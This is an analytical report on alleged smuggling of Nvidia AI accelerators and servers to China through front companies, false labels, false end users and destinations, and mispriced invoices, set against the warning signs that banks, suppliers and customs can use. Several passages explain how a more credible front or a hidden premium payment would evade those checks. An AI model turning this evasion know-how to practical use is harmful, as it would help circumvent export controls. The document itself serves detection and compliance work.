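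The Wire China, a news magazine, gives the fullest account of Hsu's plea agreement. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 accelerators from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Two Chinese companies provided the money through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. According to the Justice Department, the wires that originated in China totaled more than $50 million.

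In the first deal, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A logistics company collected the baseboards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina that November, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

The second buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. On 15 January 2025 it wired Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three parts. The first was 32 baseboards, to be collected in February. Agents from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces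 export controls, detained those baseboards when Hsu tried to export them through Atlanta.

The Wire China reported that nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo said it had made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about its identity and paperwork. The payment record fits that account, because Lenovo invoiced Hao Global and Hao Global paid, so Lenovo and its bank had no third-party payment to question. The payments from Asia had gone to Hao Global's own bank.

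#### The warehouses

After losing the Atlanta shipment, Hsu began using a group of warehouses around New York. Accelerators that Hao Global had bought reached one of them on 15 March 2025, at the request of a Chinese logistics company. That company's orders to the warehouse operator gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents.

Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn, allegedly hired workers to disguise the goods. O'Neill quotes a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses", in which Gong told members where to go and how many units to expect. The workers covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. Other labels described the boxes as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan.

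Export filings used the same description. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared goods as "adapter", stated that they needed no licence, and listed their destination as an air freight facility near Toronto airport. It left the export-control classification field blank. Some of the goods went on from Canada to Hong Kong, according to Fox.

The exporter named in these filings was a Colorado company. Agents who went to its address found a shared office where nobody had heard of it, and they could not find a valid bank account or any business activity. With the shipping papers, agents found an invoice for the company's supposed sale of 23 "Sandkyan" adapters to the Hong Kong logistics company. If the Colorado company had no bank account, the Hong Kong company can't have paid the invoice by transfer to it. The money for the hardware had gone to Texas, while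 the invoice that left the country with the goods came from Colorado.

#### The million-dollar payment

In early May the agents received information about pallets of accelerators in a New Jersey warehouse, and on 10 May a representative of the warehouse operator told them more. An undercover agent who spoke Mandarin visited two days later and asked a worker why they were changing the labels. The worker said it was for "export purposes" and suggested they not discuss it. On 13 May agents took away everything in the warehouse, worth more than $30 million.

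The people expecting the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million for their return, payable into a Houston bank account that the government had set up. A US company would send the money, and the agent was to write that company a fictitious invoice. Like the New Zealand tile invoices, this invoice would give a third party a reason to pay, and the payer's bank would have seen only a domestic business payment.

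The group wanted to inspect the goods before paying. Yuan was a senior executive of Asiacom Americas, a Virginia company that installs and manages data centres, and allegedly arranged for six inspectors, at least four of them Asiacom employees. They went through the boxes on 27 May with photographs of the Nvidia and SANDKYAN labels. Someone then wired the $1 million. Three trucks came for the goods the next morning, but agents detained the goods and moved them to government storage.

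#### Pleas and charges

Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu faces up to 10 years in prison, and the company faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Gong faces up to 10 years for conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan faces up to 20 for conspiring to violate export controls. When the Justice Department announced the case, it listed no laundering charges against any of them.

The court scheduled Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, and Gong and Yuan were due to face a jury in Houston. No sentence or verdict seems to have been widely reported by early December 2026. On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a model Hsu had admitted smuggling.

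### What the payments looked like

Hao Global had no trading history when it placed its first order, and a company that has never sold anything doesn't normally begin with $10.8 million worth of baseboards. Its bank could have seen the lack of trading from the account, and Lenovo could have asked for financial statements. Checking the company's age would have been much less revealing, and even reassuring, because it was almost ten years old by then.

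The bank could also have seen money arrive and leave in equal sums. Hsu sent Fortune Global's $1.5 million to Lenovo within two days. In total, Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, and Covering Katy reported that the company paid its supplier $53 million. An honest reseller may pass a customer's deposit straight to its supplier, so one pair of matching payments proves little. But a reseller that stays in business also keeps a margin and pays wages, rent and taxes.

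Another sign was that the payers had no apparent connection to the stated end user. Hsu told Lenovo that a Thai AI company would use the second order, but a Hong Kong logistics company paid the deposit. Logistics companies don't usually pay for the goods they move. To notice the problem, someone had to know both who was paying and who was supposed to use the accelerators. Hao Global's bank knew the payer and Lenovo knew the supposed user, but neither had an obvious reason to contact the other.

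Neither complaint mentions a report from a bank. That is weak evidence that no bank noticed, because US law makes such reports confidential.

### When the front is a real data-centre company

Hao Global was not a convincing buyer, because anyone who looked into it would have found an empty office. Other US cases involve more believable buyers. Prosecutors accuse the owner of a California technology company of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026) reported that the owner, Greg Lui, allegedly used the company, Earthmade Computer, to buy and send the goods in 2023 and 2024. Three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, allegedly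 diverted about $2.5 billion worth of servers, more than 15 times the value of Hsu's orders.

Established companies can also lease or resell accelerators openly. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of these deals may well be lawful, and a bank would have trouble telling which.

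Suppose, then, that an established data-centre or cloud company with its own revenue had placed Hsu's orders.

| Trace | Hao Global | Established data-centre firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trading history | Ten idle years, then a $10.8 million order | Disappears |
| Equal sums in and out | $1.5 million received and passed on in two days | Mostly disappears among other income and spending |
| Payers with no link to the stated end user | A Hong Kong logistics company paid and Hsu named a Thai AI company | Disappears if the firm pays with its own money; otherwise resembles customers' prepayments |
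| Order too large for the business | Any order was too large | Remains only if the order is large for that firm |
| Hardware not where the stated user would keep it | In warehouses, under false labels | Remains |

Losing unrelated payers as a warning sign matters most. Cloud companies have customers in many countries, and Nvidia has reportedly wanted them to collect prepayments from those customers, so the bank may expect a large transfer from an unfamiliar Asian company. If the firm names itself as the end user, it can also give Lenovo and the bank the same believable answer when they ask who wants the accelerators.

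People in the Gatekeeper network seem to have seen the value of using a real business. After agents detained the New Jersey goods, Yuan and two executives of Asiacom's parent company in Beijing allegedly discussed how to explain them. Fox describes a planning document in which a Singapore company buys the hardware from a US supplier and sells it to a second Colorado company, which leases it to Asiacom Americas. The last company in the chain would have been a data-centre business with offices and staff.

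Their notes list the plan's problems. The Colorado company was a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny". If they named the Singapore company as the seller, investigators might pull its records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Contracts and invoices between the companies were missing. Yuan objected that the dates on the existing documents were wrong and that changing them would be obvious.

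Some of these problems arose because the group was inventing Asiacom's role after the purchase. A firm that had been the buyer from the start would have genuine orders and invoices with the right dates. The worry about SWIFT is more useful to investigators because it applies to any front company funded by someone else. The banks that handle the transfers keep records of them, however respectable the front company is.

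Public records may also show who is behind a front company. The Wire China found that Fortune Global had no ownership link on paper to Shengda, a data-centre logistics company in Shenzhen, so a bank that checked only registered shareholders would have missed the relationship. It also found that someone had registered Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address. A supplier described Fortune Global as a Shengda subsidiary in its regulatory filings, and Asiacom's accounts listed Shengda as a major supplier in 2022.

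Comparing the size of a purchase with the size of the buyer is also still useful. A firm with annual revenue of $20 million needs outside money to buy $55.6 million worth of baseboards, so its bank can ask the lender or investor to explain. The test fails for a large cloud company, which could add 300 baseboards to a normal month's orders without the purchase looking unusual.

Unchanged electricity use is harder to explain away. The H200s in the New Jersey warehouse draw up to 700 watts each. At that rate, the 2,400 accelerators in Hsu's second order would use about 1.7 megawatts at full load, not counting processors and cooling. If a data-centre company accepts that many accelerators and its power use doesn't rise, it probably hasn't switched them on. Its electricity supplier has records of its power use, but banks don't normally ask for them.

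An established company also has employees who may cooperate with investigators. At Asiacom Americas, agents approached an employee, who agreed to provide information. On 28 May 2025 the employee reported that the company was storing Nvidia accelerators in its Virginia office and sent photographs of the boxes. A contact in China asked the employee to cut off the Nvidia labels, and the employee gave them to the agents. When the 85 accelerators left the office on 2 June, the employee sent the agents a photograph of the bill of lading. The agents traced the shipment to a warehouse in New Jersey and detained it before its flight to Taiwan.

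## False descriptions of the goods, the buyer or the destination

The papers for a shipment can be false about what the goods are, who will use them or where they will end up. A customs officer can discover a lie about the goods by opening a crate declared as "adapters" and finding accelerators. But if the crate holds servers, as declared, unpacking it won't reveal that the Malaysian company due to receive them plans to send them on to China.

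Lies about the goods are prominent in Operation Gatekeeper, where workers allegedly covered Nvidia's labels. In most other large cases, the alleged lies are about the user or the destination.

### What a tariff code reveals

A customs declaration identifies goods by a tariff code and a written description. Countries that use the Harmonized System share the first six digits of each code and can add more of their own. AI hardware falls under several codes, depending on how much of the server the manufacturer has built.

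| Product | Usual code | What the code covers | Cheap goods under the same code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerator chip, not yet on a board | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Control chips for washing machines |
| Accelerator card or baseboard | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Computer parts, or "other units" of computers | Empty computer cases; sound cards |
| Complete server | 8471.50 | Processing units | Office PCs sold without a screen or keyboard |
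| Network switch | 8517.62 | Equipment for sending and receiving data | Home Wi-Fi routers |

Customs authorities don't always agree on these codes. One may classify a baseboard as a unit of a computer and another as a part, so an investigator looking for baseboards in customs data has to search under both codes.

Even when the code is correct, an officer can tell from it that the crate should contain a computer, but not whether US rules restrict that computer. Code 8471.50 can cover a refurbished office PC, a server without accelerators, and a server that holds eight B300s and costs more than a thousand times as much as the PC.

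Tariff codes exist mainly to set duties and compile statistics. Under the World Trade Organization's Information Technology Agreement, most large trading countries charge no ordinary duty on computers, computer parts or chips. If an importer declares a server as a computer part, the government often loses no revenue, so customs officers have little financial reason to check the declaration.

US export controls classify hardware separately from tariff codes, using an Export Control Classification Number that depends on what the hardware can do. For example, 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers and boards that contain them. This number is much more informative than a tariff code, but the exporter supplies both. A blank field in the filing for a consignment of electronics, as in the Gatekeeper filings, is a reason to look more closely.

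### Value and weight

Customs officers can also test a description by dividing the declared value by the weight. Nvidia lists its DGX H200, a server with eight H200 accelerators, at about 170 kg with packaging. At the January 2026 price, the accelerators alone cost $216,000, or about $1,270 per kilogram of packed server. The server's full value per kilogram is higher because it includes the other components.

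That is a plausible price for a server. In a US case against three people named Zheng, Kelly and English, the Justice Department alleges that English ordered 750 servers in October 2023 for about $170 million, an average of $227,000 each. Servers with newer accelerators cost more. A June 2026 Taiwanese news report, reposted by the blogger dodobear (2026) in *涉走私輝達GB300至中港澳 美超微、青雲、是方電訊遭檢方搜索*, put the price of 50 servers at NT$700 million, or very roughly $450,000 each.

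The table compares the 32 servers from the Norwegian example, now fitted with H200s, with the same weight of laptop power adapters. The calculation uses an assumed weight of 300 grams per adapter and an assumed cost of $30, which is high for a wholesale price.

| | 32 servers (accelerators' value only) | Same weight of power adapters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packed weight | 5,440 kg | 5,440 kg |
| Value per kilogram | $1,270 | $100 |
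| Total value | $6.9 million | $544,000 |

If an exporter declares the servers as power adapters but gives their true value, the shipment's value will be about 13 times what is normal for power adapters of that weight. If the exporter also declares a false value of $544,000, the ratio of value to weight looks normal. An investigator then needs the payment record, because the buyer will have paid at least $6.9 million for goods declared at $544,000.

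Dividing the weight by the number of items can reveal a false description even when the declared value is also false. A declaration of 32 power adapters weighing 5,440 kg, for example, would mean that each adapter weighed 170 kg. In the Gatekeeper investigation, agents found an invoice for 23 adapters, and comparing that number with the weight of the pallets would have been a quick test.

"Adapter" can mean a power adapter or a network card. Nvidia sells network cards as adapters, and the fastest cost more than $1,000 and weigh less than half a kilogram, so they are worth more per kilogram than a server. A value of $1,270 per kilogram would therefore be normal for network adapters but absurd for power adapters. Power adapters normally fall under tariff code 8504.40 and network adapters under 8517.62, so an officer can tell from the exporter's chosen code which weight and price to expect.

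### X-rays, serial numbers and open crates

An X-ray image shows the shape and density of a crate's contents, which makes it easy to distinguish a server, a large metal case with rows of dense heat sinks, from thousands of small power adapters. It is much less useful for distinguishing a restricted accelerator from an older or permitted one, because both sit under similar blocks of metal.

Servers commonly travel by air, and international aviation rules require security screening of air cargo unless it comes from an approved shipper. Many crates of servers therefore probably go through an X-ray machine. However, the screeners are looking for explosives and have no particular reason to compare the image with the description in an export filing.

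The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has long estimated that authorities inspect fewer than 2% of the world's shipping containers. That figure is only a rough guide to air freight, and customs services don't choose consignments at random. Still, an officer probably won't open a given crate unless something in the paperwork or a tip has drawn attention to it.

Officers who open a crate can read the model name, count the accelerators and work out whether the export needed a licence. They can also copy the serial numbers, which a manufacturer with good sales records can use to find out who bought each unit, even if the exporter named on the declaration doesn't exist. This could connect a crate in Hong Kong to a purchase in Texas, which may be why the Gatekeeper workers allegedly covered barcodes as well as Nvidia's name.

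Serial-number stickers are weak evidence. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a recording from 18 December 2025 shows people swapping them the night before a US Commerce Department inspection, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Accelerators also store a serial number electronically, which a false sticker doesn't change. Reading that number usually means switching the server on, which is practical in a data centre but not in an airport warehouse.

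None of these inspections can establish who will use the servers, so investigators have to rely on what the buyer told the supplier or the licensing authority.

### False end users

Suppliers of restricted hardware commonly ask for an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the company that will operate the equipment, gives the address where it will be, and promises not to pass it on to prohibited users. The supplier keeps the statement, so customs officers may never see it, and a bank that handles only the payment almost certainly won't.

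In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the defendants and executives at another company prepared false records to show that this company was the end user, according to the Justice Department. The other company bought roughly $2.5 billion worth of servers, of which at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The contractor Ting-Wei Sun has pleaded guilty. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027.

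Prosecutors similarly allege that Zheng, Kelly and English named companies in Thailand as the buyers of servers that they meant to divert to China. Of the 750 servers that English ordered, 600 contained a chip on the US control list. The alleged lie was about the customer, and those 600 servers could still have been accurately described as containing controlled chips.

#### The 130 servers in Taiwan

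The most detailed public account of a false end-user statement comes from Taiwan. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung announced charges against nine people over 130 servers with B300 accelerators. *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the indictment. No court has ruled on it, so the details below are prosecutors' allegations.

In February 2025 the general manager of Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader, and the man who really controlled the company decided to resell AI servers. They arranged control of a company in Japan through which they could later send the servers to China, and got Flying Tiger onto Super Micro's list of approved buyers. By July they had found a Chinese customer and recruited people who knew how the suppliers checked orders. A Super Micro sales employee explained the review process so that Flying Tiger could prepare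 the right documents in advance. The employee also put Flying Tiger in touch with a senior sales manager at Nvidia who could help it get an allocation of servers.

Flying Tiger bought from Super Micro through a listed distributor, Albatron Technology, which placed the order and advanced the money. Super Micro therefore had no occasion to examine where Flying Tiger's funds came from. To Super Micro's bank, the payment would have looked like an established distributor paying for stock.

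On 8 September 2025 the general manager completed Super Micro's end-user statement. The statement named Flying Tiger as the final user, gave an installation site in Taiwan, and included a promise not to export the servers to parties under US sanctions. It also described a machine room that Flying Tiger was supposedly renting from Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-centre operator.

Orders of eight or more servers require a site inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*. AP's account puts the threshold at more than eight, but the order for 130 exceeded both. The inspection took place two days after Flying Tiger completed the statement. Flying Tiger presented a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease. The room it had actually rented clearly lacked the rack space, electricity and network capacity for 130 servers. Prosecutors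 say some of the Nvidia and Super Micro employees on the visit were in on the scheme and others were not.

A power calculation could have exposed the lie. Nvidia's server with eight B300s uses around 14 kilowatts, so 130 similar servers would need about 1.8 megawatts, not counting the building's cooling. An honest inspector could have asked for the signed lease and the amount of power it guaranteed. The supplier had a sensible rule and followed it, but those who ran the check allegedly included people who wanted the order to pass.

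Seventy-four of the servers reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors put the illegal profit at more than $21.2 million, which would be about $286,000 for each server delivered.

The other 56 servers never left Taiwan. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reported that their declared destination was Japan. *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (何, 2026) says customs stopped them after noticing irregularities, but does not describe them. The declaration might have been accurate about the next stop, since eight earlier servers did go to Japan first, but it would have been false about the final destination.

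The case therefore involves alleged lies about both the user and the destination. It is less clear whether the defendants also lied about the goods. The June report that dodobear reposted said suspects declared exports under false product names. 三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026) also mentions forged customs documents, but these could have misstated the destination rather than the product. AP's account of the indictment doesn't mention false product names. The June report also called the chips GB300s and counted 50 undelivered servers instead of 56, so some of its details may have been provisional.

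Eight of the nine defendants are charged with breach of trust and forgery. The ninth faces separate charges over money allegedly taken from a distributor. Prosecutors want the maximum five-year sentence for four of them, including the Nvidia manager. The man who allegedly controlled Flying Tiger is still at large.

The breach-of-trust charges reflect how much the scheme relied on insiders. An outsider could have forged a lease but would have found it harder to learn exactly what the reviewers wanted to see.

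### False destinations

A smuggler may be able to describe the goods truthfully and lie only about their destination. The case against ALX Solutions, a small company in El Monte, California, is largely about the destination. In August 2025 US authorities arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who are accused of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. The charge, a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, carries up to 20 years in prison.

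Prosecutors alleged in a complaint that ALX made at least 20 shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. They said ALX received its money from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024, and none from the companies it shipped to. Prosecutors did not have to prove these allegations to make the arrests.

ALX's consignees were freight forwarders, which was a warning sign. Forwarders do not use accelerators themselves, so a declaration that names one as the recipient does not identify the end user. Forwarders are consignees in many honest trades too, but ALX's bank statements would have shown a second warning sign, because the payers were in neither Singapore nor Malaysia.

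EconoTimes describes an unnamed Los Angeles case, whose description fits ALX, in which shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. Their paperwork appeared valid when they left the United States because neither destination then required a licence. A false destination could make the rest of the form look correct. If Singapore really had been the final destination, the chips would have needed no licence, so a form that described them accurately and said this would have shown no internal contradictions to an officer checking it.

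The October 2026 charges against Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, are still unproven and involve a larger quantity of hardware. Lui allegedly sent servers worth more than $300 million to China. The smuggling allegation implies that the goods or the destination were misstated or omitted, because an accurate export filing would have shown that the shipments needed a licence. The allegation doesn't by itself establish which of the two was misstated or omitted, or whether Earthmade also lied to its supplier about the end user.

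Earthmade's supplier, like Lenovo in the Gatekeeper case, could have seen only an ordinary domestic sale. To learn more, it would have had to ask who Earthmade's customers were. Customs would have had no chance to check until the servers left the country.

### The November 2026 licence rule

A new US rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, and servers that contain them, to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This makes it harder to evade export controls by falsifying only the destination. The US government issued the rule on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

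The rule took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to shipments into the five countries from anywhere, not just the United States, and to transfers within them. Some goods that were already on their way have a conditional 30-day exemption. An unlicensed consignment that arrives in Malaysia in early December 2026 may therefore still be lawful, so investigators need to check when it was shipped.

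Before the rule, a diverter using Malaysia only had to lie about whether the servers would stay there, and no US official had to approve the sale. Now the exporter has to apply for a licence and identify the end user to the Commerce Department, which can ask for evidence or inspect the site. A diverter who still ships through Malaysia and describes the goods accurately therefore needs a false end user who can pass that review.

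In the Taiwanese case, 50 of the 74 servers that reached China went through Indonesia. The new rule would have required a US licence for each of those shipments, even though the servers were leaving Taiwan. The new five-country requirement would not have covered the eight servers that went through Japan or the 56 declared for Japan. Some diversion will probably move to countries outside the list, as happened when earlier controls on China pushed trade through South-East Asia.

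#### American parents

Because the exemption is for American-owned buyers, a company's ownership matters more than before, and an American address is not enough to qualify. Asiacom Americas, for example, has an office in Virginia but would not qualify because its parent company is in Beijing.

Exporters have to report sales that use this exemption, which should give the Commerce Department a list of buyers to compare with company registers and tax records. A bank that sees a payment from China on behalf of a supposedly American-owned buyer in Malaysia would have reason to ask who the buyer's ultimate parent is.

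#### More reason to lie about the goods

The rule also gives smugglers more reason to describe goods falsely, because an export filing for "adapters" or ordinary computers doesn't prompt anyone to ask for an accelerator licence. Some smugglers who used to describe their servers accurately may now misdescribe them and risk an officer opening a crate and finding a different product.

That would make physical checks more useful, because weighing, scanning and opening crates are good ways to catch false descriptions. Customs officers in the five countries may also have fewer consignments to consider. Because Nvidia has halted server shipments to four of them, an openly declared shipment of new AI servers should be unusual enough to check individually for a licence or a US parent. A false description would put the shipment among ordinary electronics instead, where officers have to rely on weight,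 value and the exporter's history.

#### Servers that stay where they should

Another part of the rule covers hardware that never goes to China. A Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. In that case, the servers match the invoice, the Malaysian company really operates them, and they stay at the declared address.

Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight each, would reach the threshold. The threshold applies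 to the combined capacity of linked data centres.

A data centre that wants to hide such customers has to lie about who they are, even though it is the genuine end user. The evidence of that lie is in the data centre's customer contracts, its network records and the payments it receives after the servers arrive. Inspecting the shipment would not reveal it, and a visit to the building would find the declared servers installed. An investigator who closes the case when the hardware reaches its declared address will therefore miss this evidence.

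## False prices: over-invoicing and under-invoicing

A seller can describe the goods, the buyer and the destination truthfully and still put a false price on the invoice. The value that moves with the goods is then easy to calculate:

value moved = (invoiced price − true price) × quantity

If the result is positive, the value goes to the seller. If it is negative, it goes to the buyer.

In June 2026, a server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators sold openly for about $400,000 in the United States, according to 快科技, so 100 of them would cost about $40 million. The price per server is close to the rough average of $450,000 in the Taiwanese case.

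| Invoiced price per server | Total invoice | True value | Value moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500,000 | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million to the seller |
| $400,000 | $40 million | $40 million | None |
| $300,000 | $30 million | $40 million | $10 million to the buyer |

When the servers are invoiced at $300,000 each, the buyer gets servers worth $10 million more than it paid. A launderer who wants to move value to the buyer needs no further step, because the buyer can resell the servers for their full value. But a seller who wants the full price still has to collect the other $10 million another way.

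The true price must be the price at the time of the sale. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million in November, five to six times those in the United States. That implies a US price of about $570,000 to $680,000, although some of the increase since June may reflect better-equipped servers. If the true price rose from $400,000 in June to $600,000 in November, an invoice for $500,000 would have been $100,000 too high in June and $100,000 too low in November. Investigators therefore need to know when the parties agreed on the price, as well as when the seller wrote the invoice.

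### Why both sides have to agree

FATF and the Egmont Group call complicity between importer and exporter the critical part of this technique, because one of them loses money on the false price. A buyer that overpays by $10 million has to trust the seller to hold the money or pass it on. A seller that undercharges by $10 million has to trust the buyer to make up the difference. It would struggle to sue for that money because the contract it could show a court states the lower price.

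A large manufacturer is an unlikely partner in false invoicing. It sells similar servers to many customers, so its finance staff and auditors can compare prices. If it undercharged by $10 million, the sale would look unusually unprofitable. If it overcharged, it would have to pay out the excess through accounts that auditors examine. It would also have little to gain. Lenovo's infrastructure business, which sold the baseboards in the Gatekeeper case, made $17.7 billion in 2025, according to The Wire China, and $10 million is less than 0.1% of that.

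Individual employees may be easier to recruit. In the Taiwanese case, insiders at Nvidia and Super Micro allegedly helped a buyer pass the end-user review, but this did not require them to falsify their employers' revenue, as a false price would have. FATF and the Egmont Group did find large multinationals in some investigations, often because criminals had used overseas subsidiaries with looser trading relationships.

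The price is easier to falsify when the hardware is resold. A front company can buy servers from the manufacturer at the market price and resell them to a company with the same owner at any price the owner chooses. FATF and the Egmont Group describe a similar pattern in a trade in damaged cars. The criminals declared the right price when the cars left the first country, then a much lower one where the cars changed ships. The payments went through a separate network of companies in other countries.

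When a company resells hardware to a related company, no independent party can object to the price, but investigators can compare it with the manufacturer's earlier invoice. Lenovo charged Hao Global $180,000 for each H100 baseboard. If Hao Global had resold one to a sister company for $250,000 a month later, investigators could have asked why the price had risen by $70,000. Tax authorities ask the same question, because many countries require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would.

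### What a covert buyer would gain

A covert buyer is trying to get servers, so a false price is useful only if it serves another purpose. It could move money out of a country with capital controls, make the purchase look smaller, reduce import taxes or hide a smuggler's earnings. In each case someone has to make another payment, which investigators can look for.

| Possible gain | What the parties misprice | The other payment |
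| --- | --- | --- |
| Money abroad despite capital controls | Other goods, traded with a foreign affiliate | The affiliate pays for the servers |
| A smaller apparent purchase | The servers, at too low a price | The buyer pays the rest separately |
| Lower import taxes | The servers, at too low a price | The buyer pays the rest separately |
| A hidden premium for the smuggler | The servers, at their ordinary price instead of the smuggler's | The buyer pays the premium separately |

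#### Getting money abroad

The trade publication Customs Today gave an example in 2016. A Chinese company exports goods worth $100 each to its Hong Kong subsidiary but invoices them at $80. The subsidiary sells them for $100 and keeps the $20 difference in an offshore account. At that rate, the company would have to export two million items to build up the $40 million for 100 servers. It could export fewer if the goods were more expensive.

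The subsidiary's accounts would show unusually high profits for a trading company. A Shenzhen trader quoted in ChinaFile's *Trading Companies and the Business of Illusion* put the return on real trade at only 3% to 5%. The subsidiary would still have to buy the servers, directly or through a front company. This second payment would resemble the $1.5 million that Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, sent to Hao Global. The buyer would have got around the capital controls, but a bank could still ask why the company making the payment is buying accelerators.

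#### Making the purchase look smaller

An invoice that lists 100 servers at $30 million instead of $40 million still shows a very large purchase. To make the servers look like office computers, the seller would have to cut the price much further. At $4,000 each, the invoice would total $400,000, and the buyer would have to pay the remaining $39.6 million separately. The false price also wouldn't change the shipment's weight.

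#### Reducing import taxes

Servers are often exempt from import duty. Many countries charge value-added tax on imports, but a data-centre company that charges its own customers the tax can normally reclaim it. In Norway, where the rate is 25%, understating a shipment's value by $10 million would cut the import tax by $2.5 million, which such a company could normally have reclaimed anyway. The company would also have $10 million less in recorded costs to deduct from its taxable profits over the servers' life, so it could pay more tax overall. It would still owe the seller the $10 million left off the invoice.

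#### Hiding the smuggler's premium

False pricing is probably the most useful of the four techniques to a covert buyer. 快科技 reported that a B300 server cost more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) on China's black market in June 2026, around $700,000 above the US price. A smuggler could under-invoice 100 servers at their ordinary price of $40 million, so that the invoice looked normal, and collect the other $70 million separately.

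The buyer would also need a reason for paying the $70 million, because it receives no goods in return. The payment could be invoiced as consultancy. FATF and Egmont Group warn that services are hard to check because they create no import or export records. Even so, $70 million is a lot for a hardware buyer to spend on consultancy.

If the smuggler puts the whole $1.1 million on each invoice, there is no separate payment to find. But anyone who knows the US price can see that the buyer is paying far too much.

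### How much honest prices vary

The FATF and the Egmont Group list wide pricing margins first among the features that make goods attractive for trade-based laundering. A false price is hard to recognise when genuine prices vary a lot. Public prices for AI hardware vary little in some sales and enormously in others.

| Hardware | Market and date | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 baseboard | United States, October 2024 | $180,000 |
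| Mixed order of H100 and H200 baseboards | United States, January 2025 | $185,000 each on average |
| H200 accelerator | Offered to Chinese customers, January 2026 | About $27,000 |
| Server with eight B300s | United States, June 2026 | About $400,000 |
| Server with eight B300s | China, April 2026 | Nearly $1 million |
| Server with eight B300s | China, June 2026 | About $1.1 million |
| B300 server | China, November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million |
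| Used A100 server | China, June 2026 | Up to $82,000 |

#### New hardware from the manufacturer

Prices can differ little between orders when a large supplier sells to an unrelated customer. The first Gatekeeper order works out at $22,500 per accelerator and the second at about $23,200, a difference of 3%, even though two-thirds of the accelerators in the second order were newer H200s. An invoice for an H100 baseboard that was 30% too high or too low would have stood out against these prices.

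Surcharges on signed contracts make the comparison harder in 2026. A 45% surcharge would add $180,000 to the price of a $400,000 server, more than the $100,000 overcharge in the worked example. An investigator can still ask the supplier whether other customers paid similar surcharges.

Servers with the same accelerators can also differ in memory, storage, network cards and years of technical support. Prices for network switches are even less transparent because suppliers rarely publish what large customers pay, and one invoice may combine the switch with optical modules, software licences and a support contract. To check the price, an investigator needs a list of parts as well as the model name.

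#### Used hardware

A dishonest seller has more room to misstate the price of older equipment, because its value depends on age, condition and demand. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price in China after a crackdown on smuggling. A server that sold for $82,000 in June 2026 might have cost about $27,000 before the crackdown, and both could be honest prices. But this gives little benefit to a covert buyer that needs the newest accelerators.

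#### Smuggled hardware

Chinese buyers paid almost three times the US price for a B300 server in June and, if advertised prices are a fair guide, as much as five or six times in November. They paid this premium even though Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products, which should make a smuggled server worth less than a legal one.

The November figures are less certain because a vendor's highest asking price may not be what most buyers pay, and because supply was changing quickly. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s had gone on sale after the new US rule. One Shenzhen vendor was also selling to Russians and Iranians.

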